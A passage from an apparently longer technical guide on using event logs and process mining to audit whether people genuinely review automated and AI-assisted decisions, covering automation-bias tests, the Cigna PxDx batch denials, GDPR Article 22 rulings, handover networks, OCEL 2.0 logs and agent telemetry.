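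People also miss faults when they work without a tool, so for comparison the firm should show approvers some of the planted invoices without a recommendation. If they catch 70% of the faults without a recommendation and 25% when the tool recommends approval, the difference is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If they catch 25% either way, the tool has not caused the problem. Small tests give rough estimates, so if approvers catch 10 of 40 faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

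Researchers use the same design. Young cites a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues asked physicians to diagnose chest X-rays using advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Susceptibility to the wrong advice ranged from 27% to 42%, depending on the physicians' expertise. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whether the label named an AI system or a person, so at least some apparent deference to a machine may be deference to advice in general. The percentages do not transfer to invoices, where the faults are different and the approver may handle dozens of cases an hour.

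### Cigna's batch denials

The best-documented case of approvers apparently signing off without deciding involves no machine learning. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

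According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

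Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. ProPublica could not establish how many claims in the system ended in approval, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate an override rate.

In an event log, each of these denials would appear as the right activity in the right place, under the name of a qualified doctor. The signs of trouble would be the batches, the speed and the unopened patient files. Appeals would reveal little, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 blood test as not medically necessary. He lost his first appeal, and an outside reviewer found the test justified seven months after it was done.

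Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) summarises their allegation that Cigna denied thousands of claims en masse "without meaningful medical review". Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

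The judge later ruled partly in Cigna's favor, accepting that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remained, along with a class the court had not yet certified (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The case was still open on 24 August, when the parties asked for more time in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

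### What counts as human involvement in law

European law also distinguishes between deciding and merely signing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article protects individuals, so it would rarely cover invoices from companies, but it can cover loans, insurance claims and dismissals.

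The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a bank with a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. An event log can supply this kind of figure, but the Court set no percentage, and high agreement alone cannot show whether a lender relied on the score or reached the same view independently.

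Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers over alleged fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that their review was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court ordered the company to disclose more about its automated profiling, including the drivers' fraud probability scores.

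Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

An event log can help with parts of this test. Records of opened documents help show whether the reviewer considered the relevant data, and correct overrides show that reviewers could change the outcome and sometimes did. Competence is harder to establish from a log, although reviewers' responses to planted errors give some indication. A firm in Uber's position that could produce only a column of employees' names would have little evidence to offer a court.

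## Mapping handovers between staff, bots and service accounts

A log that records who made each decision can also show who passed the work to whom. If approvers used to get invoices from clerks and now get them from an AI tool, the tool may be determining which invoices people see. Research on such relations between resources is called organizational mining, as in Song and van der Aalst's *Towards Comprehensive Support for Organizational Mining*.

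### Counting handovers

The basic measures come from a 2005 paper by van der Aalst, Reijers and Song, *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*. Whenever one event directly follows another in the same case, their simplest rule counts one handover of work from the resource of the earlier event to the resource of the later one. The counts form a matrix, with a row for each resource that passes work on and a column for each that receives it. Dividing by the number of possible handovers makes logs of different sizes comparable:

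W(i, j) = (number of times j directly follows i) / Σ(|c| − 1)

Here |c| is the number of events in case c, and the sum runs over all cases.

Assume that the invented firm's clerks handed every invoice straight to an approver before the tool arrived. In the quarter afterwards, with the clerks and the approvers each treated as one group, the matrix is:

| From / to | svc-score | Approvers | svc-pay |
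|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| svc-score | 200 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Approvers | 0 | 0 | 1,505 |

The counts add up to 5,705, so the weight of the link from the tool's account to the approvers is 1,700/5,705, or 0.30.

The clerks no longer pass anything directly to the approvers. Every invoice now goes through the tool's account, svc-score, and 300 go from there to payment without reaching an approver. Of these, 200 are automatic approvals and 100 are bypasses. The entry from svc-score to itself distinguishes the two groups because it counts the 200 invoices that the account scored and then decided. An analyst who hides such self-links to tidy the diagram loses that distinction.

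The matrix records only the order of events, so it does not establish that the tool controls the flow. The tool may only supply a score, while a rule that an administrator wrote in the workflow software decides where the invoice goes. Some logs also record when a resource assigns or reassigns a task, and van der Aalst and colleagues regard these events as particularly informative because they express explicit power relations. If the log recorded svc-score itself assigning the 1,700 invoices to approvers, the evidence that it controls the flow would be much stronger.

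The matrix also doesn't show how the approvers handled those 1,700 invoices. They passed on 1,505 and 195 stopped with them, but the counts would be the same whether or not they read the invoices. The totals also don't distinguish the 25 decisions that went against the tool's recommendation.

Analysts can change the counting rule by including indirect handovers, by counting each pair of resources only once per case, or by counting only steps that depend on each other according to a process model. These three choices combine to give eight versions of the measure. Including indirect handovers can hide the tool's role, because each indirect handover still counts, multiplied by a factor β between 0 and 1 for every event in between. With β = 0.5, the 1,700 invoices that went from a clerk through the tool to an approver would add 850 to the link between clerks and approvers, although no clerk handed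 an approver anything directly.

### Shared cases, similar tasks and subcontracting

The measure for joint work ignores the order of events. It divides the number of cases that two resources share by the total number of cases for one of them, so the result depends on which resource's total is used. The tool's account appears in all 1,700 of the approvers' cases, which gives 1,700/1,700 = 1. An approver appears in 1,700 of the tool's 2,000 cases, which gives 0.85. In the other 300 cases, the firm paid the invoice with no recorded decision by a person.

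Task similarity compares what resources do, even if they never share a case. The analyst counts how often each resource performs each activity and measures the distance between these profiles. The Hamming distance depends only on whether a resource ever performs an activity. By this measure, the tool's account differs from an approver in one activity out of four (scoring), while a clerk differs from an approver in two, so the tool looks more like an approver than a clerk does. Pearson's correlation also depends on how often each activity occurs. The tool's 2,000 scores then outweigh its 200 decisions, and its correlation with an approver is −0.24. The Hamming distance is therefore better for finding software that has started to make decisions, though listing every account that has ever performed the decision step is simpler.

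Subcontracting means that one resource performs a step between two steps performed by another. The invented log contains no examples, but if the firm let svc-score make the payments as well, every invoice that a person approved would go from the tool to an approver and back to the tool. The measure would classify the approvers as the tool's subcontractors. That label would fit the sequence, but the approvers might still have full authority to reject invoices.

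### What a central position means

Betweenness, a common measure of how central a resource is in a network, depends on how often the resource lies on the shortest paths between others. Before the tool arrived, the approvers were on the only path from the clerks to payment. Now the shortest path runs from the clerks through svc-score to svc-pay, and the approvers' betweenness is zero even though they decided 1,700 invoices. If the analyst ignores link weights, a single invoice that went straight from the tool to payment would be enough to produce this result.

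Centrality does not measure authority. Van der Aalst and colleagues tested their measures on 4,988 invoice cases involving 43 employees at a provincial office of the Dutch public works department. When they showed the results to managers, the highest scorers typically turned out to be administrative assistants, who helped prepare and complete every invoice. Some senior staff in the contractual and financial departments had low scores, possibly because they delegated much of the work to their juniors.

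Project leaders, who had to certify that goods had arrived before the office could pay for them, were also near the bottom. A low score can therefore mislead anyone studying approvals, because a person whose consent is essential may appear only once in a case and have few connections. A service account that every file passes through can have a very high score without deciding anything.

The network was more useful for finding questions to investigate than for ranking people. The managers suspected that staff were sending invoices to the wrong colleagues, who then sent them back. A further analysis found this in over 17% of invoices. Auxiliary logins, which system administrators and managers used in exceptional circumstances, appeared at the edge of the network. One manager remarked that auditors could derive this type of information too.

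### Telling people from software

None of these measures can say anything about human approval until the analyst has labelled each resource as a person, a rule-based bot or an AI agent. The usual clues are all fallible:

| Clue | What suggests software | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A prefix such as "svc" or "batch" | Software may run under an employee's login |
| Working hours | Activity at night and at weekends | Some people work late, and some software runs only in office hours |
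| Regularity | Events at the same minute every night | A person may have scheduled the job |
| Speed | Many decisions within a second | A person may have approved a whole list with one click |

These clues are of little use for telling a rule-based bot from an AI agent, since both can work quickly and at any hour. Fixed rules should treat two invoices with identical data the same way, while an agent built on a language model may not. But differences in treatment can also come from data missing from the log, and an agent can be consistent. It is safer to ask the IT department for a register of service accounts that lists the software behind each one and when that software changed.

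In the master's thesis *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows*, Houwer (2020) looked for human decisions in a partly automated process for handling IT support tickets. Houwer tried to adapt a method for detecting bots that pose as players in online games. According to Houwer, Choi and colleagues had grouped players by style of play and then trained a classifier to find the bots in each group.

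The experiment failed. The cleaned log had 45,131 events from 11,746 tickets but only eight attributes, mostly statuses and times, and none recorded who had acted. The decision-mining software could not build a decision tree from so few attributes. Houwer also found no established list of traits that distinguish human work in an office process, so he wrote a behaviour model by hand, but it was incompatible with the software meant to compare the models. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, had more than 50 attributes and earlier research on styles of play.

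The idea therefore remains untested for office work. A firm with a good register could test it more fairly by training a classifier on accounts whose users it knows for certain, then applying the classifier to the doubtful ones. This would identify accounts to investigate but would not prove who used them.

### Logins that hide who acted

All of this assumes that each login corresponds to one person or one program. With shared logins, several people appear in the log as a single, very busy approver. Shared logins also defeat tests for segregation of duties. If Peters registers an invoice under his own name and approves it with a shared login, the log shows two different resources.

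One person with two logins causes the same problem. At the Dutch office, an employee who should have had a clear role in handling contracts was isolated in the task-similarity network. A manager realised that she also appeared elsewhere in the network under another user name. The managers had not known this and considered it highly undesirable for compliance. They could identify her only because the researchers showed them real names, a practice that raises legal questions about monitoring workers.

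**Agents acting under a person's credentials** are harder to find. If Weber lets an AI agent work through the approval queue with Weber's login, the agent's decisions pass the rule "decide only by a person" and the handover matrix looks the same as before. Decisions during Weber's holiday or a sudden change of pace would be suspicious, but an agent that works only while Weber is at the office might leave neither sign. The dependable remedy is to give the agent its own identity and record, for each event, both the agent that acted and the person it acted for.

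**Several models can also share one account.** The invented firm might replace the model behind svc-score in the middle of the quarter, or send difficult invoices to a second model, and the matrix would still show one resource. Suppose one model scores 1,600 invoices and gets 1% wrong, while another scores 400 and gets 10% wrong. The account's overall error rate is 2.8%, which hides the second model's higher rate. Each scoring event should therefore include the model's name and version.

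Finally, **a person may click through a queue that software has assembled**. Suppose Weber opens a list of 50 invoices that the tool has marked as safe and approves them all with one click. The log gains 50 decisions under Weber's name, and the matrix gains 50 handovers from the tool to a person, as if Weber had examined each invoice separately. The login is correct here, unlike in the other cases, but software chose the invoices. Identical timestamps can reveal the single click, unless the system processes the approvals one after another. If each decision carried a batch number and a record of what selected the invoices, analysts could distinguish these approvals from individual reviews.

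### People and batch accounts in a real purchasing log

These problems appear in the public log from *BPI Challenge 2019*, a process mining competition. The log comes from a multinational maker of paints and coatings and has 1,595,923 events from 251,734 purchase order items. According to its description, it has 607 human users and 20 batch users, which are automated processes. The two types are distinguished by name, and some events have no user.

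In *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (2019), Porter, Masse and colleagues at the consultancy CKM Analytix removed about 0.5% of the events because their dates were out of range. Of the remaining events, 25% had "NONE" as their user. The busiest human account performed 10% of all events, and the busiest batch account performed only 2.4%.

The team's other figures limit how events could be split between human and batch accounts. People's work on six common activities alone made up 49% of all events, and another 25% have no user, so at most about 26% can be recorded under batch accounts. Between 49% and nearly 73% are recorded under human accounts. The true share of human work could be even higher, because people may also have performed some or all of the events without a user.

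People and software both appear in the steps closest to approval:

- **Releasing blocked invoices.** The firm blocks some invoices until the goods arrive. According to *BPI Challenge 2019*, either a user or a regular batch process can lift the block. Porter and colleagues found a group of busy human accounts that specialised in this step.
- **Confirming services.** After someone approves the record of a service, a batch account called batch_06 typically creates the receipt that the invoice must match. The median time from creating the order to recording the receipt was zero, and the team suspected that the firm had automated something it should not have.
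- **Clearing invoices for payment.** Two human accounts were by far the most active specialists here, but 4% of these events, representing 7% of the value, had no recorded user.

Account names are not always reliable either. Batch accounts were active at all hours, while most human activity was on weekdays between about 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. But some accounts with human names created purchase requisitions at midnight or 1 a.m. on working nights. Porter and colleagues thought these looked like scheduled jobs, but an analyst who relied on the names would count them as human work.

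The same uncertainty affects the team's test for segregation of duties. In 3,384 completed cases, worth €61.4 million, the same human account both created the order item and recorded a receipt of goods. These cases deserve investigation, but scheduled jobs might have produced some of them, and the test cannot detect a person who used two accounts.

The full network had more than 600 resources and was too complicated to read, so the team drew only the 112 that had each performed over 3,000 compliance-relevant events. This cut-off, like a filter on rare variants, can hide emergency logins or a senior approver who signs a few large orders.

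*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), which also examines decisions with few precedents, uses the log to estimate how much of the process an AI agent could handle. It labels every event's actor as human or system, so events without a user have no separate class. The next step was hardest to predict after a change to the approval of a purchase order, and people had handled most of the least predictable situations. However, Pal and Bhattacharya simulated the agent from the historical records. The log contains only people and conventional batch processes, so it can test methods for separating those two, but not methods for recognising an AI agent.

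## Following one AI output across linked cases

The methods so far follow one invoice at a time, but a single AI output can affect many invoices. Suppose the invented firm's tool also rates suppliers and uses the ratings when it scores their invoices. One wrong rating could then distort dozens of scores across several purchase orders and several weeks. A log with one case column cannot represent this well, because treating each invoice as a case reduces the rating to a value repeated in many rows, while treating each supplier as a case mixes the steps of unrelated invoices.

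### One click, forty invoices

Approving a whole list with one click causes the same problem. Suppose Weber's list has 40 invoices, five from each of eight purchase orders. The firm registers, scores and pays each invoice separately, which makes 121 events with the single approval. To get an ordinary event log, the analyst has to "flatten" these data by choosing one type of object as the case. The software then copies each event once for every object of that type and drops events that have none.

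| Chosen case | Register | Score | Decide | Pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual events) | 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 121 |
| Invoice | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Purchase order | 40 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 128 |
| Approval list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (van der Aalst and Berti, 2020) defines three problems that flattening can cause. One is convergence, in which an event refers to several objects of the chosen type, so the software copies it into several cases. If each invoice is a case, Weber's click becomes 40 decisions. *Removing Operational Friction Using Process Mining* (2021) warns that this is especially misleading when events carry times or costs. If Weber had the list open for four minutes, an average of six seconds per invoice, the flattened log may contain 40 reviews of four minutes each, or 160 minutes of apparent review.

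Divergence means that events about different objects end up in the same case and seem to depend on each other. With the purchase order as the case, each trace has five registrations, five scores, one decision and five payments. Most discovery algorithms would draw loops, although no invoice repeated a step. Divergence can also hide a bypassed approval. Suppose a sixth invoice on one of these orders went straight from scoring to payment the day after Weber's click. The order's trace would still pass the rule "pay only after decide" because it has a decision before that payment, even though the decision concerned only the other five invoices.

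The third problem, deficiency, is that flattening drops some events. *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023) notes that in a log organised by purchase order, purchase requisitions that never led to an order may go unnoticed. If an AI tool screened the requisitions, the log would contain only those that led to an order, and the tool would seem never to reject any.

### The OCEL 2.0 format

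An object-centric event log keeps the click as one event that refers to 40 invoices. The most widely adopted format is OCEL, short for Object-Centric Event Log. Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023), in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*, set out the current version, which a firm can store as a relational database, an XML file or a JSON file. It has four main parts:

- Events each have a type, a timestamp and any number of attributes, such as the user.
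- Objects, such as invoices and orders, each have a type and attributes. An attribute's value can change, and each new value has its own timestamp.
- Event-to-object relations link an event to the objects involved. A qualifier describes each object's role in the event.
- Object-to-object relations link, for example, an invoice to its purchase order, also with a qualifier.

Version 1.0, from 2020, had no object-to-object relations, qualifiers or changing attribute values.

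In the specification's worked example, an employee named Mario buys notebooks without approval. He enters the invoice at 09:00 on 2 February 2022 but does not create the purchase order until 17:00. Sam, a financial controller, blocks payment at 07:30 the next morning. Mario removes the block at 23:30, and on 28 February a user called "Robot" pays the invoice.

The invoice's attribute "is_blocked" goes from No to Yes and back to No. An auditor who saw only the final value could not tell this invoice from one that was never blocked. In OCEL 2.0, the value at any moment is the latest one recorded up to then, so the auditor can see that the invoice was blocked for 16 hours.

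However, the format does not link a changed value to the event that changed it. Berti and colleagues left this link out deliberately, so an analyst has to match changes to events by time. This could fail if a person and a service account changed the same invoice at the same moment. *Object-Centric Event Logs* (2024) proposes linking each change to the event that caused it.

Qualifiers also need care because they are free text. One in the example describes Sam's action as a "payment block due to unethical maverick buying". That is a judgement about Mario's conduct, and anyone who finds such a phrase in a real log should ask who wrote it.

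### Recording a score, a model version and a prompt

OCEL 2.0 lets a firm define its own object types, including types for AI outputs. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists what a record of a model-based decision may need: the model and its version, the exact input, the settings, the confidence, the decision rule and the resulting action. For invoice INV-1041, the invented firm could record the two central events like this:

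| Event | Object | Object type | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 3 March, 09:13 | INV-1041 | Invoice | assessed |
| | RAT-12 | Supplier rating | input |
| | PROMPT-7 | Prompt | instructions |
| | MODEL-3 | Model version | model used |
| | OUT-1041 | Score | result |
| Decide, 3 March, 14:47 | INV-1041 | Invoice | decided |
| | OUT-1041 | Score | shown to approver |

The score's value, say 83, is an attribute of OUT-1041. The firm could store it as an attribute of the invoice instead, but the log would then not show which score the approver saw. If the tool rescored the invoice at 14:40 while Weber still had the old page open, looking up the invoice's score at 14:47 would return the new number. If each score is a separate object, the decision can refer to the one that was on the screen. The score object also connects the two events, which OCEL 2.0 cannot relate directly.

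Suppose the firm discovers in April that the tool based rating RAT-12 on another company's accounts. The analyst searches for scoring events with RAT-12 as an input and finds 60. She traces the resulting scores to 48 decisions by people and eight by the tool's service account. The firm paid the other four invoices without a recorded decision. It can now review 60 invoices instead of 2,000. The analyst also knows that the 60 doubtful scores share a cause, whereas in a flat table they would look like 60 independent errors.

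Software can collect much of this automatically. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes a program that wraps calls to a language model and stores the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. Linking these records to invoices requires a shared identifier. If a firm may not copy confidential documents into its log, *AuditWeave* (2026) suggests storing a hash, a short code calculated from a document's contents. The hash can prove which file the model read, but only if someone has kept that file.

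"Shown to approver" is a weaker claim than "used by approver". *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) distinguishes the facts that materially governed an action from those that a system merely retrieved. A log can record that a score appeared on the screen or that the approver opened its explanation, but the firm needs a test, such as planting wrong recommendations, to find out whether the score changed the decision.

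Conformance checking for these logs is also less mature than their format. Object-centric Petri nets, a common model for such logs, do not track which particular objects belong together, as *To bind or not to bind?* (2025) points out. A check against such a net might therefore accept an invoice that someone approved using another invoice's score.

### A language model and claim handlers at If

The insurer If P&C Insurance has about 4 million customers in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Some of its claims contain "claim parts" that need special treatment, though the company keeps their exact nature confidential. Claim handlers look for these parts, and investigators then decide which ones to pursue. *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of giving the handlers' task to a language model in one of the company's 77 lines of business.

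The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the claim descriptions and the handlers' notes. On a test set labelled by investigators, the fifth version of the system found 81% of the claim parts when working in English and 69% in Finnish. The company estimated that its handlers found 70%. The system went into production on 25 September 2024, and for five months the model and the handlers worked in parallel. The team then extracted an OCEL 2.0 log whose object types included claims, notes, claim parts, employees and the AI model.

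| | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 3,743 |
| Claim parts that handlers reported | 68 |
| Claim parts that the model predicted | 1,034 |
| Investigations opened | 26 |
| – handlers and model both found the part | 18 |
| – only the model found it | 5 |
| – only handlers found it | 3 |

The model flagged 15 times as many claim parts as the handlers did, but investigators opened only five investigations that the handlers' reports would not have covered. There were too few investigators to open more. They had always picked the most important claim parts, and now they had far more to pick from. The bottleneck had moved from finding claim parts to investigating them, and the company was trying to expand its capacity to investigate.

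The log is an incomplete record of human oversight. Investigators opened a case for 23 of the model's predictions but not for the other 1,011. They may have read and dismissed some of these, but the log has no activity for dismissing a prediction, so dismissed predictions look the same as those nobody read.

Some of the 26 investigations began before the model scanned the claim. The model later predicted the same claim part, but its prediction could not have influenced the investigator. Khayatbashi and colleagues included these cases because they matched investigations and predictions through the claim, which makes sense for measuring what the model can find. The figure of 18 therefore measures agreement between the model and the handlers. To find which investigations the model prompted, an analyst would have to exclude those that began before the scan.

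A technical fault also inflated the raw counts. Messages between the systems sometimes timed out, and the log then recorded the same prediction more than once. These duplicates appeared in the graph as a loop from the prediction step back to itself. The team took the figure of 1,034 from the arrow leading into the step, which counts each prediction once.

The team found the object-centric graphs useful for its own analysis, but the managers and other staff who saw them could not interpret them, even after the team removed some object types. For the presentation, the team flattened the filtered logs by claim and showed ordinary directly-follows graphs. Every activity was related to a claim, so flattening removed no activity types. However, the audience relied on filtering that they would have found hard to check.

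Nobody verified most of the 1,034 predictions. The company's experts said that claim parts in 27.6% of claims matched their expectations and that the handlers' 1.8% was too low. But if handlers found 70% of claim parts, as the company had estimated, their 68 reports would imply a total of about 97. Either the handlers missed far more than that estimate allows, or most of the model's predictions were wrong.

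The test results suggest that false alarms were at least part of the explanation. The test set was balanced, so presumably half of its claims contained a claim part. In that case, the English version wrongly flagged about 19% of the claims without one. If the model made errors at the same rates in live use, about 610 of its 1,034 predictions would be false. This estimate is rough because live claims may differ from the test set, but checking a random sample of the predictions would have shown how common false alarms were.

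The 26 investigations cannot replace such a sample, because investigators chose them by business criteria. The study also treats a claim part as genuine once an investigator has opened a case, regardless of the outcome. Three of the four authors list e-mail addresses at If. The first author, from Linköping University, led the process mining, but two of the If authors supplied the data. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis while the definition of a claim part is confidential.

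### Relations that expire

For each claim, the If team kept only the latest note before the scan, because OCEL 2.0 cannot mark a relation between a claim and an old note as expired. The same limitation affects approvals. If a manager reassigns a purchase order from Weber to a colleague, the log may link the order to both of them without showing who was responsible on a given day.

*Detecting Dynamic Relationships in Object-Centric Event Logs* (Gianola, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) explains why the events alone do not settle such questions. Suppose one event links an order to employee p1 and a later event, "change order manager", links it to p2. The second employee could have replaced the first or joined them. To conclude that p2 replaced p1, the reader has to know from another source that an order has only one manager. Removals are also ambiguous, because an event called "reduce order" that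 lists item 2 could mean that item 2 was removed or that it remains.

They solve this by reading each event as a snapshot of the relations that hold after it. They add four more assumptions, including that each event has exactly one main object, whose type is the same for all events of that activity. In nine of 12 public logs, they found a possible main object type for every activity. They could not tell from the data alone whether the events were snapshots, though nothing in the logs' descriptions contradicted this.

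A batch approval breaks the assumption about main objects if the main object is the invoice, because Weber's click refers to 40 invoices. If the firm also records the approval list as an object, the list can be the main object and store the filter that selected the invoices.

AI outputs can also go out of date. If the tool replaces rating RAT-12 with a corrected one, decisions based on the old rating do not change automatically. *Correct Is Not Governed* proposes recording which decisions depend on a superseded fact, so that a firm can redo only those. The search that found 60 scores based on RAT-12 gives the invented firm such a list. If the rating also had an end date, the firm could find scores that used it after the correction.

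Several proposals would let the format itself record when relations expire. *Object-Centric Event Logs* suggests treating relations as attributes that can change over time. In *Time and Relations into Focus*, Hooshyar, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) propose an extended data model, gOCED, that covers relations which begin and end. They also want to support relations between events, so that a firm could link a decision directly to the scoring event behind it. But according to *String Diagrams for Process Mining* (2026), the standard still has no built-in way to record how relations between objects change over time. For now, a firm can create a separate object for each assignment of an approver and give it start and end dates.

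### Choosing a viewpoint

An analyst using an object-centric log can postpone choosing a case, but still needs one to count approvals. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (Calegari, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) uses "viewpoint" for the object type, or set of types, from whose perspective an analyst looks at the log. Weber gave 40 approvals from the viewpoint of the invoice and one from the viewpoint of the approval list. Both figures are correct, and a report on human oversight should include both.

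Another option is to treat everything linked as one case. *Defining Cases and Variants for Object-Centric Event Data* (2022) defines cases as graphs of events and objects instead of simple sequences. But some objects, such as a product or a truck, appear in many otherwise unrelated cases and merge them. A model version is an extreme example. If the log records model versions as objects and the invented firm's tool used one version all quarter, all 2,000 invoices become a single case.

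In *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes*, Kumar (2026) tries to prevent such mergers. The analyst chooses a main type of object, such as the order, and excludes certain other types before linking the rest. On a log of 1,000 events with 114 orders, this produced 40 cases. The largest contained 11 orders connected through four shared packages, none of which contained items from all 11.

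But Kumar's rules would not reliably exclude model versions. One rule excludes a type if each main object belongs to exactly one object of that type, as each order belongs to one customer. This rule excludes model versions only if the tool scores each invoice once, so it would no longer apply if the firm rescored some invoices with a new version. Another rule excludes a type if at least 30% of events refer to several objects of that type, but a scoring event refers to only one version. The analyst would have to exclude model versions by hand when defining cases, and keep them in the log to trace errors.

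Khayatbashi, Rafiei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enriching Object-Centric Event Data with Process Scopes* that process boundaries are subjective and that software cannot always discover them. In their method, the analyst writes rules for which events and objects belong to a process, and the software adds the process to the log as an object linked to all of them. The rules can be exported with the log, so a second analyst could see, for example, whether the first had left out the supplier ratings.

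## Agent traces as event logs

A scoring tool usually adds one event to an invoice's history, but an AI agent can add dozens because it works in a loop. A language model chooses a step, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Suppose the invented firm replaces its scoring tool with an agent in the second quarter. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order, has a second agent check the supplier, and recommends approval or rejection, but a person still has to decide. Most of the agent's steps are recorded in its telemetry and not in the ERP system. Engineers collect this telemetry to find faults and control costs, and an analyst has to convert it before using it to study approvals.

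### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

An agent trace consists of spans that share a run identifier. Each span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, end, status and other attributes. The span for an agent's whole run contains the spans for its model and tool calls, and each inner span stores the identifier of the span that contains it. Some frameworks also record a span when one agent hands work to another. In others, the analyst has to infer the handoff from the start of the second agent's span.

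OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for naming such data. Three of its operations for generative AI cover most of what an agent does:

| Operation | What the span covers | Typical attributes |
|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | One run of an agent | Agent's name and identifier, conversation identifier |
| chat | One call to a model | Provider, model requested, model that answered, amount of text |
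| execute_tool | One use of a tool | Tool's name, identifier of the call |

By default, software that follows the conventions should not record prompts or model outputs, which can be long and confidential, or the arguments and results of tool calls. The operator has to turn on recording for these. With default settings, a trace can therefore show that an agent used a payment tool at 10:02 but not which invoice it paid. The conventions also have no standard field for an invoice or claim number, although developers can add their own.

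In version 1.37, from August 2025, OpenTelemetry still gave these conventions the status "Development", meaning names can change between versions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, for example. A log that covers several software updates may hold the same fact under two names, so the analyst should note which version of the conventions each program used.

### From twelve spans to six events

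Run 7f3a of the firm's new agent has 12 spans: two agent invocations, six model calls and four tool calls. The analyst first has to choose the case. The run is the natural choice for debugging the agent, but the case should be the invoice for studying approvals, because the approver's decision belongs to the invoice and happens hours after the run has ended.

The next step is to decide which spans count as events. The outermost span covers the whole run, so keeping it alongside the spans inside it would count the same work twice. Five of the six model calls only chose the next step, and the analyst can leave them out. The remaining model call wrote the recommendation. Together with the four tool calls and the handoff to the second agent, that makes six events:

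| Activity | Start | Resource | Identifier in the span | Can this row alone be joined to INV-2207? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | 10:02:04 | invoice-agent | INV-2207 | Yes |
| Read purchase order | 10:02:09 | invoice-agent | PO-884 | Only if the order has one invoice |
| Hand over supplier check | 10:02:15 | invoice-agent | None | **No** |
| Check supplier | 10:02:19 | supplier-agent | Supplier 3310 | **No**, the supplier has many invoices |
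| Recommend approval | 10:02:28 | invoice-agent | None | **No** |
| Request approval | 10:02:36 | invoice-agent | Ticket T-593 | Only if the approval system kept the ticket number |

The run identifier normally links rows to an invoice when they cannot be joined on their own. The first row links run 7f3a to INV-2207, and the other five rows belong to the same run. But the invoice number in the first row is a tool-call argument, which default settings don't record. Without it, the analyst can assign all six events to a run but not to an invoice. The join can also fail at the handoff to the supplier agent. If that agent is a separate service that starts its own run identifier, its check won't be joined to the invoice, even though the other five rows will.

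If the join fails, the history of INV-2207 contains only its registration, Weber's approval at 15:20 and the payment, which wrongly suggests that Weber decided without any AI recommendation. Matching by time instead is unreliable because the agent may process thirty invoices in the same minute. The firm can avoid the problem by adding the invoice number to every span and storing the run identifier with the approval request in the ERP system. A run that handles several invoices needs the object-centric format.

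Where nobody passed the number on, software can sometimes reconstruct the links from recorded content. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for identifiers, file names and web addresses that appear in one tool's response and again in a later tool's arguments. It treats exact matches as links and weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model may propose corrections, but the program accepts only those that respect the order of events. The program keeps the exact links distinguishable from the guesses, which an auditor would need. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 true links in ten agent traces by hand and call the results promising, but they have not yet given an error rate. Their two demonstrations come from physics and genetics. The method needs the tool arguments, so it can't repair telemetry that left them out.

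The analyst also needs the status of each span. If a payment call times out and the agent tries again, the trace has two payment spans, and the analyst has to check the payment system to see whether the firm paid once, twice or not at all. When tool calls run at the same time, their order in the log is not meaningful.

### Giving the steps names

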